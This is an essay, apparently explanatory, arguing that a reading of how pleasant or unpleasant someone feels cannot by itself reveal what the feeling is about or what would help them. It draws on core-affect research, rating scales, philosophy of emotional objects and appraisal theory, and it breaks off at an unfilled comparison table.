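# Why a measure of how good or bad someone feels cannot show what the feeling is about

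## What a valence readout measures, and the argument in outline

In the psychology of emotion, valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, from very bad to very good. A valence readout is any measurement that reports only valence, such as the number a patient circles on a card to rate how they feel, or a software score for how pleasant a facial expression is. Most emotions are also about something, which philosophers call the emotion's object. People are afraid of something, angry at someone or sad about a loss. The claim is that a valence readout, taken alone, cannot show what the object is, and so cannot show what would help the person or what they want changed. This matters for clinical rating scales, emotion-recognition software and any system that treats a measured feeling as a guide to what people want.

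### Valence, arousal and core affect

Researchers usually pair valence with arousal, which is how activated or calm a person is, in body and in feeling. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, James Russell (2003) called the pair core affect, meaning a person's valence and arousal at a given moment, considered apart from any cause or object. On his account, everyone always has a core affect, which can be plotted as a single point on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy, and the vertical axis runs from sleep to frenetic excitement. The point moves gradually or suddenly as things happen. Russell compares core affect with felt body temperature. Someone can notice being hot without having the word "hot" and without any belief about whether the sun or a fever is the cause. Pride, on this analysis, is feeling good about oneself,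 which adds a cognitive component, "about oneself", to the core affect of feeling good.

Published ratings show roughly where emotion words fall on the valence and arousal axes, with zero as neutral on each. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a paper on emotion in images, gives contentment 0.75 for valence and 0.22 for arousal, and sadness −0.896 and −0.424. In the ratings that *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) uses to check a language model's guesses, "excited" has a valence of 0.62 and an arousal of 0.75, and "bored" has −0.65 and −0.62. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* (Fisher-Fox, Prestigiacomo and Cyders, 2024) describes calm as pleasant and low in arousal, and anger and distress as unpleasant and high in arousal.

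A feeling can be very unpleasant and still low in arousal. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* rates sadness as strongly unpleasant but below neutral in arousal. These ratings count against the paper's own description of arousal as the intensity of an emotion, which some other writers also use.

Many models add a third axis, dominance, which Marchetti (2026) describes in *Conscious experience and emotion* as the degree of control one feels in relation to an object. Dominance falls outside core affect because, on this description, it involves an object.

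Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, found that emotion theorists use "valence" for the positive or negative character of a whole emotion, and also for that of some aspect of an emotion. Russell similarly complains that researchers have labelled the same axis evaluation, liking, approach, utility and hedonic tone, which are different things. Liking always has an object. When someone answers "How much did you like the meal?" with a number, the object of that rating comes from whoever wrote the question. "How do you feel?" names no object, and an answer to it on a scale is a valence readout in the strict sense.

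### What the instruments pick up

Rating scales record what people are able and willing to say about how they feel. The Feeling Scale, which is in common use, has eleven points from −5 to +5. In *Acute Effect of Physical Exercise on Negative Affect in Borderline Personality Disorder*, participants were asked seven times during the experiment to "estimate how good or bad you feel right now", and rated their arousal on a companion scale from 1 to 6. *Feeling of Pleasure to High-Intensity Interval Exercise* lists the verbal labels: −5 is very bad, −3 bad, −1 fairly bad and 0 neutral. A −4 has no label and lies between bad and very bad.

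Such scales agree with one another only moderately. *Effects of psychophysiological stress on perceptual responses*, which used the Feeling Scale with overweight and obese adults, gives correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 between that scale and the Affect Grid, a square on which people mark their pleasantness and arousal with a single cross. The two instruments therefore share only about a sixth to a third of their variance, so even the size of a reading needs to be interpreted with some caution.

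Some valence readouts use people's expressions. *VAD-Net* (2025) describes a face-reading model for educational settings, for which annotators rated faces for valence, arousal and dominance using written definitions. A model trained on such ratings estimates how pleasant an annotator would judge the person's state to be, so it measures the person's feeling only indirectly. In *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025), a vision-language model (a system that takes both images and text) scored pictures of people. Its average valence score was 8.51 for happiness, near 5 for surprise and neutral expressions, and below the midpoint for the remaining emotions. Electrodes on the face can detect muscle activity too slight to see, and Russell cites a review that found a general positive–negative dimension in such recordings.

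Heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance (how readily the skin passes a small current, which sweating increases) loosely follow arousal. Russell notes that these measures correlate poorly with each other, and that people's reports of their own arousal are only weakly related to any one of them, though more strongly to a composite. A racing heart can accompany terror or delight, so these measures are not valence readouts on their own.

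EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Both pick up something related to valence, but a statistical model has to convert the signal into a number. Fu (2025), in the textbook *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, treats EEG as one input to emotion-recognition systems, alongside faces, voices and recordings from the heart and muscles. *Current Mood vs. Recalled Impacts of Current Moods* lists EEG among the methods that support a dimensional description of affect, but cautions that not all the methods converge on valence and arousal.

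Rating scales and face-reading software are used to measure valence today, and facial electrodes, EEG and fMRI serve as research tools. A brain sensor that gives a dependable −4 for any person on any day remains hypothetical. It would also need validation, which Russell expects to come first from self-report for any new indicator. The argument does not depend on noise or poor calibration, so it would hold even if such a sensor existed. A perfect reading of −4 would show how bad the person feels but not what the feeling is about.

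### Felt pleasantness and motivation

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain algorithms and AI, uses "valence" for a motivational signal in the brain. When it is positive, the thought a person is having tends to persist and may lead to action, and when it is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. *Valence series appendix A* distinguishes this signal from a second one, felt pleasure and displeasure, which Byrnes calls hedonic tone.

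On his model the second signal is a weighted average of hedonic tone and a guess that the brain has learned from experience. Write *h* for hedonic tone, *g* for the guess and *w* for the weight on hedonic tone, between 0 and 1:

motivational valence = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *g*

Someone who is cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The walk is mildly unpleasant (*h* = −2), but the learned guess about the outcome is good (*g* = +3). With *w* = 0.3, these invented values give −0.6 + 2.1 = +1.5, so the person climbs the stairs while feeling slightly worse than neutral, which is wanting without liking. Byrnes thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that he will come to see the appendix as importantly wrong, and the circuit he proposes may well need revision. The distinction between wanting and liking does not depend on the circuit, since people do pursue things that are unpleasant to do.

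A sensor on the motivational signal would measure something different from the Feeling Scale. It could read positive in a student who is revising at midnight and feels wretched. Byrnes also ties his valence to particular thoughts, so anyone with access to the thought would also know what it was about, but the signal's value alone would give only a sign and a size. The argument below concerns felt pleasantness.

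### Four people at −4

Suppose four people rate how good or bad they feel on a scale from −5 to +5 on the same evening. The scale works, all four answer honestly, and each gives −4. Ana is grieving for her father. Ben is angry at a manager who took credit for his work. Chloe fears tomorrow's exam. Dev feels guilty about lying to a friend.

A second number, for arousal, might separate feelings that have the same valence. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) gives coordinates for the nearest emotion words, computed from text embeddings, numerical representations of meaning that a model learns from large amounts of text.

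| Person | Feeling and object | Reading | Nearest word | Valence of the word | Arousal of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | grief for her father | −4 | grief | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Ben | anger at his manager | −4 | anger | −0.45 | +0.26 |
| Chloe | fear of the exam | −4 | fear | −0.44 | +0.29 |
| Dev | guilt about a lie | −4 | remorse | −0.27 | −0.19 |

Anger and fear have almost the same coordinates. Grief and remorse are some distance away, lower in arousal and less unpleasant, so on these figures an arousal reading might distinguish Chloe from Dev but would hardly distinguish her from Ben. But the coordinates describe words, and a word's position does not determine how any one person feels. Ana's grief can be as unpleasant and as agitated as Ben's anger. Russell counts acute grief and guilt, along with anger and fear, among the unpleasant states of high activation, whereas the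 text-derived figures place grief and remorse lower.

### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Feelings such as these four have an object, and they involve an appraisal, which is the person's evaluation of the situation against their concerns.
2. Many different combinations of object and appraisal give the same valence reading.
3. Nobody can read off the object from whatever caused the feeling.
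4. What would help the person, and what the person wants changed, depend on the object and the appraisal.

Therefore the reading alone settles neither what the feeling is about nor what should be different.

The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let the reading *r* be a function of the object *o*, the appraisal *a* and everything else that affects how someone feels, *z*, such as sleep or illness:

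*r* = *f*(*o*, *a*, *z*)

By the second premise, *f* takes the same value for many different pairs of *o* and *a*, so no rule can recover the right *o* from *r* in every case, just as nobody can recover two numbers from their sum. By the fourth premise, what would help also depends on *o* and *a*. Ana and Ben have the same *r* but need different things, so no rule can determine the remedy from *r* in every case either. One such example is enough to prove the logical point, but it matters in practice only if such examples are common, which is an empirical question.

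Premise 1 is limited to "feelings such as these four" because scholars disagree about whether all emotions have objects. Marchetti reports that most think they do, while some dissent, citing euphoria, depression and apathy. He considers the dispute largely terminological, because it depends on whether sensations inside the person count as objects. Ben is angry at his manager however the dispute is settled. The appraisals differ as clearly as the objects do. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* mentions that people evaluate, among other things, whether they or someone else caused the situation and how hard it will be to cope with. Dev holds himself responsible for the lie, and Ben blames another person.

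Russell supports premise 2, although he has more reason than most to defend the two-dimensional map. He lists ten unpleasant states, including anger, fear, guilt and acute grief, and grants that all of them might occur with identical core affect. He also concedes that his 1980 dimensional model does not adequately explain how fear, jealousy, anger and shame differ. He therefore treats core affect as one component of an emotional episode and looks for the differences in the other components. This is a theorist's judgement, not a measurement, and a finer recording of the face, body or brain might still separate states that the two dimensions do not distinguish, but it would then be measuring more than valence.

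Premise 3 blocks the natural reply that we can learn what a feeling is about by finding what caused the reading. Finding the cause sometimes works, since the exam both causes Chloe's fear and is what she fears. But Russell stresses that many things act on core affect at once, including hormones, time of day, immune activity, the weather and the accumulated stress of a week at work, and he holds that people have no direct access to these causal connections. On his account, the object is whatever the person takes to be the cause, and the person can be mistaken. If Ben slept badly, that may account for part of his −4, but his anger is still at the manager.

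Premise 4 is the step from what a feeling is about to what anyone should do. Chloe might want help with revision, or a postponement. Ben wants his name on the work. Dev may want to confess, and no one can give Ana back what she has lost. Russell writes that displeasure "quantifies the problem", and that the specific action depends on an assessment of circumstances and resources, a goal and a plan. But he also points out a difficulty for this premise, which is that people often act on core affect directly, without regard to any object, as with the morning coffee and the evening brandy. A brandy might lift all four readings to −2, but Ben would still want his name on the work. The premise therefore looks safer for what people want changed than for what would make them feel better.

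The conclusion is only about what a reading can show alone. A reading can still give some evidence of a feeling's object without identifying it. For example, −4 makes it less likely that Chloe has just heard she passed, and the exam on her calendar for the morning is a further clue. If Ben's readings fell before every meeting with the same manager and recovered at weekends, an observer would begin to suspect the manager, and anyone who asked Ben would probably learn the rest. The four premises leave open how much such additional information can reveal about the object, and how much the reading still adds once someone has asked.

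## What it means for a feeling to be about something

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. The term is technical and unrelated to acting on purpose. Beliefs and desires have this property, since a person believes that something is so and wants something to happen. Premise 1 of the argument is that feelings such as Ana's grief and Ben's anger have it too.

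### Particular and formal objects

In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), the philosopher Anthony Kenny distinguished two senses in which an emotion has an object. The particular object is what the emotion is about, such as a dog or a remark. The formal object is the property that the person implicitly ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates this with fear. People can be afraid of almost anything, but they take whatever they fear to be dangerous, so danger is the formal object of fear. The formal object of anger is a slight, and that of sadness is a loss. Philosophers often borrow these descriptions from the "core relational themes" of appraisal theory in psychology.

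In *The Rationality of Emotion*, Ronald de Sousa (1987) divided the particular objects of emotions into targets and propositional objects. A target is the specific entity the emotion is about. A propositional object is a fact or state of affairs, real or imagined. An emotion can have one without the other. If someone loves Mary, she is the target, but there may be no proposition that captures what they love about her. Someone can also be angry that their life has turned out a certain way without being angry at anyone.

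| Person | Target | Propositional object | Formal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | her father | that he has died | a loss |
| Ben | his manager | that the manager took credit for his work | a slight |
| Chloe | tomorrow's exam | that she may fail it | a danger |
| Dev | himself | that he lied to his friend | a wrong of his own |

Dev's target is debatable, since it could also be the lie, or his guilt could have no target. The propositional object often matters more than the target to someone who wants to help. Someone who knew only that Chloe was afraid of the exam would not know whether she feared failing it, panicking in the hall or sitting next to a former boyfriend, and revision would help only with the first. The formal object matters too. If Ana's father had ignored chest pains for a month, she might be both angry with him and grieving for him, and both feelings would have the same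 target.

Ratcliffe (2018), in *Emotional Intentionality*, argues that an emotion has a specific content and also involves a wider disturbance of the world in which the person encounters its object. Even a full entry in the table can leave out this wider disturbance. Ana's grief is for her father, but his death may also change how the kitchen and the weekend feel to her.

Philosophers disagree about whether an emotion represents its formal object. Perceptualists, who model emotions on perception, hold that fear of a dog represents the dog as dangerous. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni hold that the fear represents only the dog, and that fearing is itself a way of taking the dog as dangerous. *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* explains their view by comparison with belief. A belief that it is raining represents the rain but not also the truth of "it is raining",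 because believing is already taking something as true. The argument does not depend on which view is right, because on both views a description of Chloe's fear has to mention the exam as well as the danger.

### Objects and causes

Suppose someone who has slept for four hours snaps at their partner for leaving a cupboard open. The lack of sleep produced most of the irritation, but the person is irritated at their partner about the cupboard. Price (2006) describes a similar case in *Affect Without Object*. Annie comes home irritable, perhaps because she is tired or has drunk too much coffee. When her colleague Bill phones about a problem at work, she snaps at him and slams down the phone. There are two good explanations of why she snapped. Her anger with Bill for calling her at home gives her grounds for what she did, and her irritable mood explains her behaviour as an instance of a familiar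 causal pattern. Bill's call is part of her grounds, but the coffee is part of only the causal explanation, and she would not mention it if someone asked what she was angry about.

The object of a feeling need not exist. A man lies awake, afraid of a burglar downstairs, when the cat has knocked over a glass. He is afraid of a burglar, not of the cat, although there is no burglar to have caused his fear. Definitions differ on whether his fear has a target. *Emotions, moods, and intentionality* quotes de Sousa's definition of a target as "an actual particular to which that emotion relates". By that definition the man's fear has no target, although it still has a propositional object, that someone has broken in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows imaginary targets and gives Homer Simpson as an example of someone a person might love.

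An emotion's object and cause can also occur at different times. A woman opens an email this morning and learns that her brother sold their mother's ring two years ago. The email set off her anger, but she is angry about the sale. A sensor that tracked her valence over time would record a drop when she opened the email. Chloe fears an exam that has not happened yet. Shargel (2014) recounts in *Emotions without objects* that Kenny used such cases to argue that an emotion's object is not always its cause, since a future event cannot cause anything now. Strictly speaking, Chloe's fear is caused by her expectation of the exam, not by the exam itself.

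These examples suggest a closer link between an emotion's object and its cause, which Kenny found in Descartes. On this view, an emotion is about the same thing as the thought or perception that set it off. The man thought there was a burglar, the woman read about a sale, and Chloe is picturing the exam. If this is right, anyone who could identify the thought would also know what the emotion is about. But an outside observer usually knows only about the noise, the email or the bad night.

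Kenny rejected the proposal, arguing that people would then know what they were afraid of only by "induction and tentative hypothesis", and that this is sometimes obviously untrue. Chloe, for example, does not have to work out that she is afraid of the exam. Experiments on misattribution show that people can be wrong about what caused a feeling. But the tired person who blames all their irritation on the cupboard is still right about who they are irritated with.

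### Fit and justification

An emotion's object makes it possible to ask whether the emotion is justified. If someone asks Ben why he is angry, he can point to the manager's presentation. Nobody can justify the taste of chocolate or a pain in the lower back in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although both have explanations. The same is true of Ben's −4 if we consider it only as an amount of unpleasantness. The number can measure how he feels accurately or inaccurately, but we cannot ask whether he is right to feel that way until we know what he feels bad about.

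An emotion is fitting when its particular object has the property that its formal object describes. Fear of a shark swimming alongside you is fitting because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is a harmless but realistic replica, the fear is not fitting, but it is still warranted because the evidence points to danger. Fit is also separate from morality and self-interest. Amusement at a funny but sexist joke can be fitting even if it is morally wrong and makes everyone in the room lose respect for the person who laughs.

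Fit requires more than a true proposition. *Emotional Truth* argues that even when an emotion's object is a proposition, the truth of that proposition does not define the emotion's success. Suppose Ben's manager did present the work as his own, but Ben had agreed to this beforehand and forgotten. The proposition that angers Ben is true, but his anger does not fit because the manager has not slighted him.

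What would help Ben depends on whether his anger fits what happened. If it does, someone at work has to correct the record. If the manager credited him on a slide that he missed, telling him so may be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is angry at Tom for bad-mouthing them to a colleague, and who is unlikely to stay angry after learning that Tom did no such thing. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, describes this in terms of direction of fit. When someone fears a harmless thing, the fear should change, whereas the world has to change to satisfy a desire. Information may remove an unfitting emotion, although many people go on fearing flights that they believe to be safe. The same −4 could come from a fitting or an unfitting emotion.

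Sensations may also be about something, which makes their contrast with emotions less sharp. Price counts pain as a state that represents injury, and on that view a pain in an uninjured arm would misrepresent the arm. Even so, nobody could give their reasons for having the pain. Some philosophers deny that there are reasons for emotions either, and Tappolet describes the question as a current focus of debate. The argument does not need such reasons, because an emotion could still fit or fail to fit its object without them.

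### Moods and objectless feelings

Arguments for premise 1 usually start from examples. William James held that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. According to Tappolet, the main objection to such theories is that they give the emotion either no object or the wrong one. A feeling of a racing heart is about the heart, if it is about anything, whereas fear of an approaching bear is about the bear. This argument is convincing in the cases of the bear and Ben's manager, but less convincing for someone who is elated or depressed and cannot say what about.

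A fifth person, Esi, wakes up at −4 with nothing in particular wrong. The philosopher Peter Goldie (2000) held that moods like hers have an object, the world as a whole. On his view, moods differ from emotions only in degree, by being less specific. Someone still anxious the morning after a fright in the night may naturally say they are anxious about everything, or about nothing in particular. Goldie's view explains how a mood could be fitting or unfitting, which would be hard to say if moods had neither a particular nor a formal object.

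Price objects that if apprehensive people took everything to be threatening, we would expect them to feel at least a weak urge to flee or cower. Instead, they stay on the lookout. She therefore treats apprehensive and irritable moods as states of vigilance with generic content. An irritable mood represents offensive behaviour as more likely than usual in the near future, without specifying who will offend or how. When too much coffee produces the mood, it is a false alarm. Price offers this as a viable alternative to other accounts, and grants that claims about what moods are for are hard to establish.

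Price also distinguishes moods from objectless emotions. Dannie wakes in the night in a panic, afraid of nothing in particular, with an overwhelming feeling that something terrible is about to happen. On Price's account, her panic represents a threat as present now and gives her an urge to act, but it does not specify what the threat is. This seems to describe such episodes better than "fear of everything" does. It also means that a person can be certain they are afraid without being able to name the danger.

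Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, finds an object for depression in a different way. To a depressed person, a blue sky or a favourite piece of music no longer seems good, and the fact that nothing seems good itself seems bad. Esi's feeling would then be about that fact, though a low mood can have a purely chemical cause.

Esi's feeling has a very general object if Goldie, Price or Carruthers is right about her, and no object if they are all wrong. This is a reason to keep premise 1 limited to feelings such as the original four. A valence readout of −4 also does not show whether the person feels bad about anything in particular. An observer who assumed that Esi did might go looking for a difficult manager when she needs sleep or medical treatment.

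### Shargel's case against particular objects

Daniel Shargel denies premise 1 for ordinary anger and fear as well. He argues that emotions have no particular objects and are like moods in this respect. In his view, fear makes a person more sensitive to anything that seems dangerous, and the thing they are "really" afraid of has no special status. He limits his argument to basic emotions such as happiness, anger and fear, and leaves guilt and shame for later, so it does not directly cover Dev.

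Shargel proposes that an emotion has a particular object only if it influences behaviour in ways specific to that object, rather than in the same way for all objects of that type. He derives this criterion from how we treat beliefs. If we know only that Jane believes something, we know nothing about what she will do. If Sam sees a pen on her desk and forms a belief that affects her behaviour towards pens and pencils equally, we have no basis for calling it a belief about a pen.

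His evidence is an experiment by DeSteno and colleagues (2000). Participants first described events in their lives that had made them angry, sad or happy. After a check that this had produced the emotion, they estimated how common unrelated events were, such as how many of 20,000 drivers would be sharply cut off that day, or how many of the 50,000 students at Ohio State would lose someone close to them within a year. The participants could easily tell that their feelings came from the memories, not from the drivers or the students. Even so, those who disliked mental effort gave higher estimates for events that matched their emotion, with anger raising the estimates for offences and sadness those for losses. Those who enjoyed mental effort gave estimates for these events that were too low.

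The overcorrection is important for Shargel's argument because it suggests that the emotion affected everyone's judgement automatically, and that the more industrious participants then tried to remove its influence without knowing how large it was. He concludes that anger itself spreads to offences of every kind, and that a separate, effortful process of correction sometimes confines it to one person. In daily life, a man who sees a giant spider runs from it because it is the only dangerous-looking thing in the room and fear strengthens his existing desire to avoid harm. Shargel compares this with hunger. When people say they are hungry for ice cream, their hunger is a general state that strengthens a desire for ice cream.

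The experiment gives good evidence that emotions spill over onto unrelated matters, but much weaker evidence that they have no object, because the participants never had to respond to the people they were angry with. An emotion could slightly affect judgements about all offences and strongly affect judgements about one offender. Shargel calls this reply perhaps the most persuasive defence of the usual view, and admits that he has not disproved object-specific effects. He argues from parsimony that a general emotion and a correction process can explain the findings without a third process that picks out an object. A more direct test would give angry people, with no time to correct themselves, a chance to retaliate against either of two equally offensive colleagues, only one of whom had provoked the anger. Shargel's theory predicts that they would be about equally hostile to both. That seems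 unlikely, but the experiment he relies on does not rule it out.

If Shargel is right, premise 1 needs rewording. Ben's anger would have no object, but it would come with a belief that his manager took credit and a desire to have his own name on the work, which do have objects. "What the feeling is about" would be shorthand for what the thought that set it off is about. The conclusion would follow even more directly, since no measurement of the anger alone could show an object that the anger does not have. Demian Whiting's view would have a similar consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes emotions on this view as purely pleasant or unpleasant feelings that occur together with thoughts, and only the thoughts have objects. A perfect valence readout might then capture the whole of Ben's emotion without showing that his thoughts were about his manager. The encyclopedia presents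 the view as unpersuasive because most researchers who introspect report that the emotions themselves have objects.

The experiment also supports part of the case against relying on valence. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but they raised the estimates for different events, so the effects of emotions depend on more than how bad they feel, even if emotions have no particular objects.

### Whether valence has content of its own

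So far, valence has meant only an amount of pleasantness or unpleasantness. Many philosophers think that it also represents something. If they are right, one might object that a good enough measurement of valence could reveal what it represents, and with it what the feeling is about.

Carruthers compares two theories of the content of valence. On the imperative theory, negative valence is the command "less of this!" and positive valence is the command "more of this!". On the evaluative theory, which he defends, valence represents how good or bad something is, in a graded way that requires no concept of goodness or badness. One of his arguments concerns people who cannot stop looking at a gruesome accident. A command to have less of the experience should make them look away, but if their horror represents the scene as very bad, it makes sense that the scene holds their attention, because bad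 things are important to know about.

Versions of the imperative theory differ over what "this" refers to in the command "Less of this!". When someone meets a grizzly bear in a forest, "this" could refer to the bear's approach, to the experience of seeing the bear approach, or to the whole unpleasant experience including the command, which would then amount to "less of me!". Carruthers rejects the first version because the urge to get away from the bear arises separately from valence. The choice of version would matter to anyone trying to help, since a sedative could satisfy "less of me!" without stopping the bear.

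On every version, though, what "this" refers to depends on the context, as with "here" or "me". Carruthers describes the brain as binding valence signals into the contents of perception, memory or imagination. If *v* is the sign and size of the valence and *c* is the content into which the brain has bound it, Chloe's state is (−4, the exam) and Ben's is (−4, the manager's presentation). A valence readout gives only *v*, so it is −4 for both. Both states would carry the command "less of this!" at the same strength, but "this" would refer to the exam in Chloe's case and the presentation in Ben's.

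Under the evaluative theory, the number also means that something seems considerably bad to Chloe, but the readout leaves out *c*, the thing that seems bad. Carruthers compares valence with the sense of approximate number, which lets people see roughly how many things there are without counting. An impression of "about twelve" does not include what there are twelve of. There may also be more than one *c* at once. In an example he discusses, a crowd applauds a saint, who feels proud of what he has done and is mortified by his own pride. A single rating of how the saint feels would combine the pride and the mortification.

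A brain scanner might one day recover *c* as well. Carruthers reports that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, is thought to bind valence to what a person is sensing or imagining. A scanner that decoded both would show what seemed bad and how bad it seemed, but it would be measuring the person's thoughts or perceptions as well as the valence.

One neurological case comes close to separating how bad a feeling is from what it is about. A stroke had damaged the areas of a man's brain that register sensations from the left side of his body. When researchers stimulated his left hand with a laser, he felt no pain sensation there, but he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder" that he wanted to avoid. He said that none of the words they offered him, including "hot", "cold", "touch" and "burning", applied. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward,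 who defend the imperative theory, interpret this as valence with no object. Carruthers replies that the man still felt something bad happening in a vaguely defined part of his body. This is a single case, and it concerns pain, not emotion. Still, the man could not say what was being done to his hand, even though he felt the unpleasantness himself and so had better access to it than any sensor would have.

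## Appraisal and what it adds to good or bad

Someone can know that Ben feels bad about his manager's presentation without knowing how Ben sees it. He might think that the manager stole his work, or that he should have spoken up himself. This evaluation is the appraisal in premise 1. According to appraisal theory, people's appraisals play a crucial part in producing their emotions and in determining whether they feel, say, anger or guilt. Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, credit Magda Arnold with first using the word in this sense in 1960. Richard Lazarus used the idea in his work on stress, and in the 1980s several researchers developed similar theories largely independently.

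### From "bad" to a particular emotion

Klaus Scherer proposed in 1984 that people appraise an event in a fixed sequence and that the feeling changes at each step. Suppose Ben is sitting in the meeting when a chart he made appears on the screen. It catches his attention, and almost at once something feels wrong. Further checks usually follow, especially when the first impression is bad:

- **Relevance:** whether the event matters to him. Ben spent six months on the work.
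- **Certainty:** whether he understands what is going on. The chart is his, and the only name on the slide is the manager's.
- **Fit with goals:** whether the event helps or hinders what he wants. He wanted his colleagues to know that he had done the work.
- **Responsibility:** who or what caused it. The manager did, and Ben thinks it was deliberate.
- **Control and power:** whether anyone can change the situation, and whether he can. The manager could correct the slide, and Ben could insist on it.
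- **Standards:** whether someone has broken a norm. People should not take credit for the work of others.

Ben is now angry. A few moments earlier, when something merely felt wrong, "bad" would have described his feeling fairly completely.

Theorists generally assume that people often answer these questions automatically and unconsciously. They disagree about whether the checks follow a fixed order and whether all of them have to occur. Ellsworth and Scherer suggest that when some appraisals are missing or stay ambiguous, a person may be unable to find a more specific word than "good", "bad" or "upset". They think moods may be like this, because moods have valence but lack a responsible agent. Esi's −4, with nothing in particular wrong, fits that description.

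Scherer distinguishes control from power. A situation is controllable if anyone can influence it, whereas a person has power if they can influence it themselves, perhaps with help. Someone facing an aggressor may become angry if they judge themselves to be stronger, or afraid if they judge the aggressor to be stronger, and may switch between anger and fear as the aggressor approaches or bystanders react.

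The pattern of appraisals also goes with an action tendency, which is what the emotion inclines the person to do. This tendency does not determine what they do. A frightened person is inclined to run, but may not run if they notice that the threat is aimed at someone else or decide that looking aggressive will scare the attacker off.

### Lazarus's core relational themes

*Emotion and Adaptation* (Smith and Lazarus, 1990) divides appraisal into two parts. Primary appraisal covers whether a situation matters to the person and whether it is consistent with what they want. Secondary appraisal covers who deserves the blame or credit, whether the person can change the situation, whether they can cope with it emotionally, and whether they expect it to improve. Each emotion has a core relational theme, which sums up its pattern of appraisals as one kind of harm or benefit.

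| Emotion | Core relational theme | Distinguishing appraisals | What it motivates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Blaming someone else | Another person is accountable | Removing the source of harm and undoing the harm |
| Guilt | Blaming oneself | Oneself is accountable | Making reparation |
| Anxiety | Ambiguous danger or threat | Low or uncertain ability to cope emotionally | Avoiding potential harm |
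| Sadness | Irrevocable loss | Little ability to change the situation, little expectation that it will improve | Getting help, or letting go of a lost commitment |
| Hope | Possibility of improvement | High expectation that the situation will improve | Continuing to try |

All five emotions have the same primary appraisal, that something matters and is not as the person wants it to be. This includes hope, although it usually feels better than the other four. Smith and Lazarus left pride, relief and other positive emotions for later work, and Lazarus took up pride in *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion*. Philosophers borrow Lazarus's themes to describe formal objects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he originally meant them to identify the evaluations that cause emotions.

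Smith and Lazarus criticise the concept of stress for being largely one-dimensional, and the same criticism applies to valence readouts. They argue that if we know someone is under stress, we know that something important is going against them, but we learn much more about their situation and how they see it if we find out that they are angry rather than anxious or guilty.

Small differences in appraisal can also separate emotions that look alike. Dev, who blames himself for lying, might be angry at himself and think, "You idiot, what did you do that for?" Or he might feel guilty and think, "What have I done?" On this account, guilt calls a person's self-worth into question, while anger at oneself doesn't have to.

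### What separates one unpleasant emotion from another

In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate how they had appraised each situation. The researchers had proposed eight dimensions of appraisal: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (whether the situation was fair) and perceived obstacles. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) reports that the ratings fell along six dimensions instead. Pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty remained, while responsibility and control combined into two new dimensions, one for whether oneself or someone else was the agent and the other for whether people or impersonal circumstances were in control.

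Pleasantness accounted for more of the variation across the 15 emotions than any other dimension, but it did little to distinguish the unpleasant emotions from one another. The participants were rating how pleasant the situation was, which is not quite the same as how they felt, but the result is close to what premise 2 would predict. Agency separated the unpleasant emotions best:

- Shame and guilt went with seeing oneself as the agent.
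- Anger, contempt and disgust went with seeing someone else as the agent.
- Sadness, and to a lesser extent fear, went with seeing impersonal circumstances as in control.

Fear also stood out for uncertainty, frustration for high attention, and boredom and disgust for low attention. But shame and guilt had very similar patterns, as did anger and contempt.

Memories of a single, pure emotion may be simpler than everyday emotional experience, so Smith and Ellsworth studied students before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Most students reported blends of two or more emotions, especially before the exam. In the recalled cases, anger had been associated with unpleasantness, someone else's agency, effort and certainty. Among the students, the first two associations held but the last two did not. Guilt was not reliably linked to seeing oneself as responsible, which the researchers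 thought might be due to the setting.

Ellsworth and Smith then reversed the procedure. They assigned 240 Stanford undergraduates to ten conditions and, without naming any emotion, asked them to describe a past experience with a given appraisal, such as an unpleasant time when they felt that someone else was responsible. The students rated their appraisals on 19 scales and how well each of 25 emotion words described what they had felt. Experiences chosen for who or what was in control differed in anger, sadness and guilt as the researchers had predicted, but those chosen for certainty or attention did not show the predicted differences. The evidence that responsibility distinguishes unpleasant emotions is therefore much better than the evidence that certainty does, and uncertainty may be less central to Chloe's fear than the theory suggests.

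### The Ortony, Clore and Collins model

Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a model in 1988 that arranges appraisals as a branching tree. People are pleased or displeased about the consequences of an event in light of their goals, approve or disapprove of an agent's action in light of their standards, and like or dislike an object in light of their tastes. "Object" here means a thing with appealing or unappealing qualities, which is narrower than the object of an emotion.

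Each branch divides further. For events, the model separates consequences for oneself from consequences for other people, and prospects from things that have already happened. Chloe is displeased at the prospect of failing, so the model classes her feeling as fear. Her fear will turn into relief if she passes and into an emotion the model labels "fears-confirmed" if she fails. Ana is displeased about something that has already happened, which the model classes as distress.

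Some emotions combine two branches. Ben disapproves of what his manager did and is displeased about the consequences for himself, which is anger in the model. Dev disapproves of his own action and is displeased about what came of it, which is remorse. The model covers 22 emotions in this way. Its rules are explicit enough to program, and *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* used the event branch as a prompt for a language model.

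### The four people compared

The table fills in one plausible set of appraisals for each person.

| Person | Reading | Object | Goal at stake | Who is responsible | Certainty | Control | Action tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
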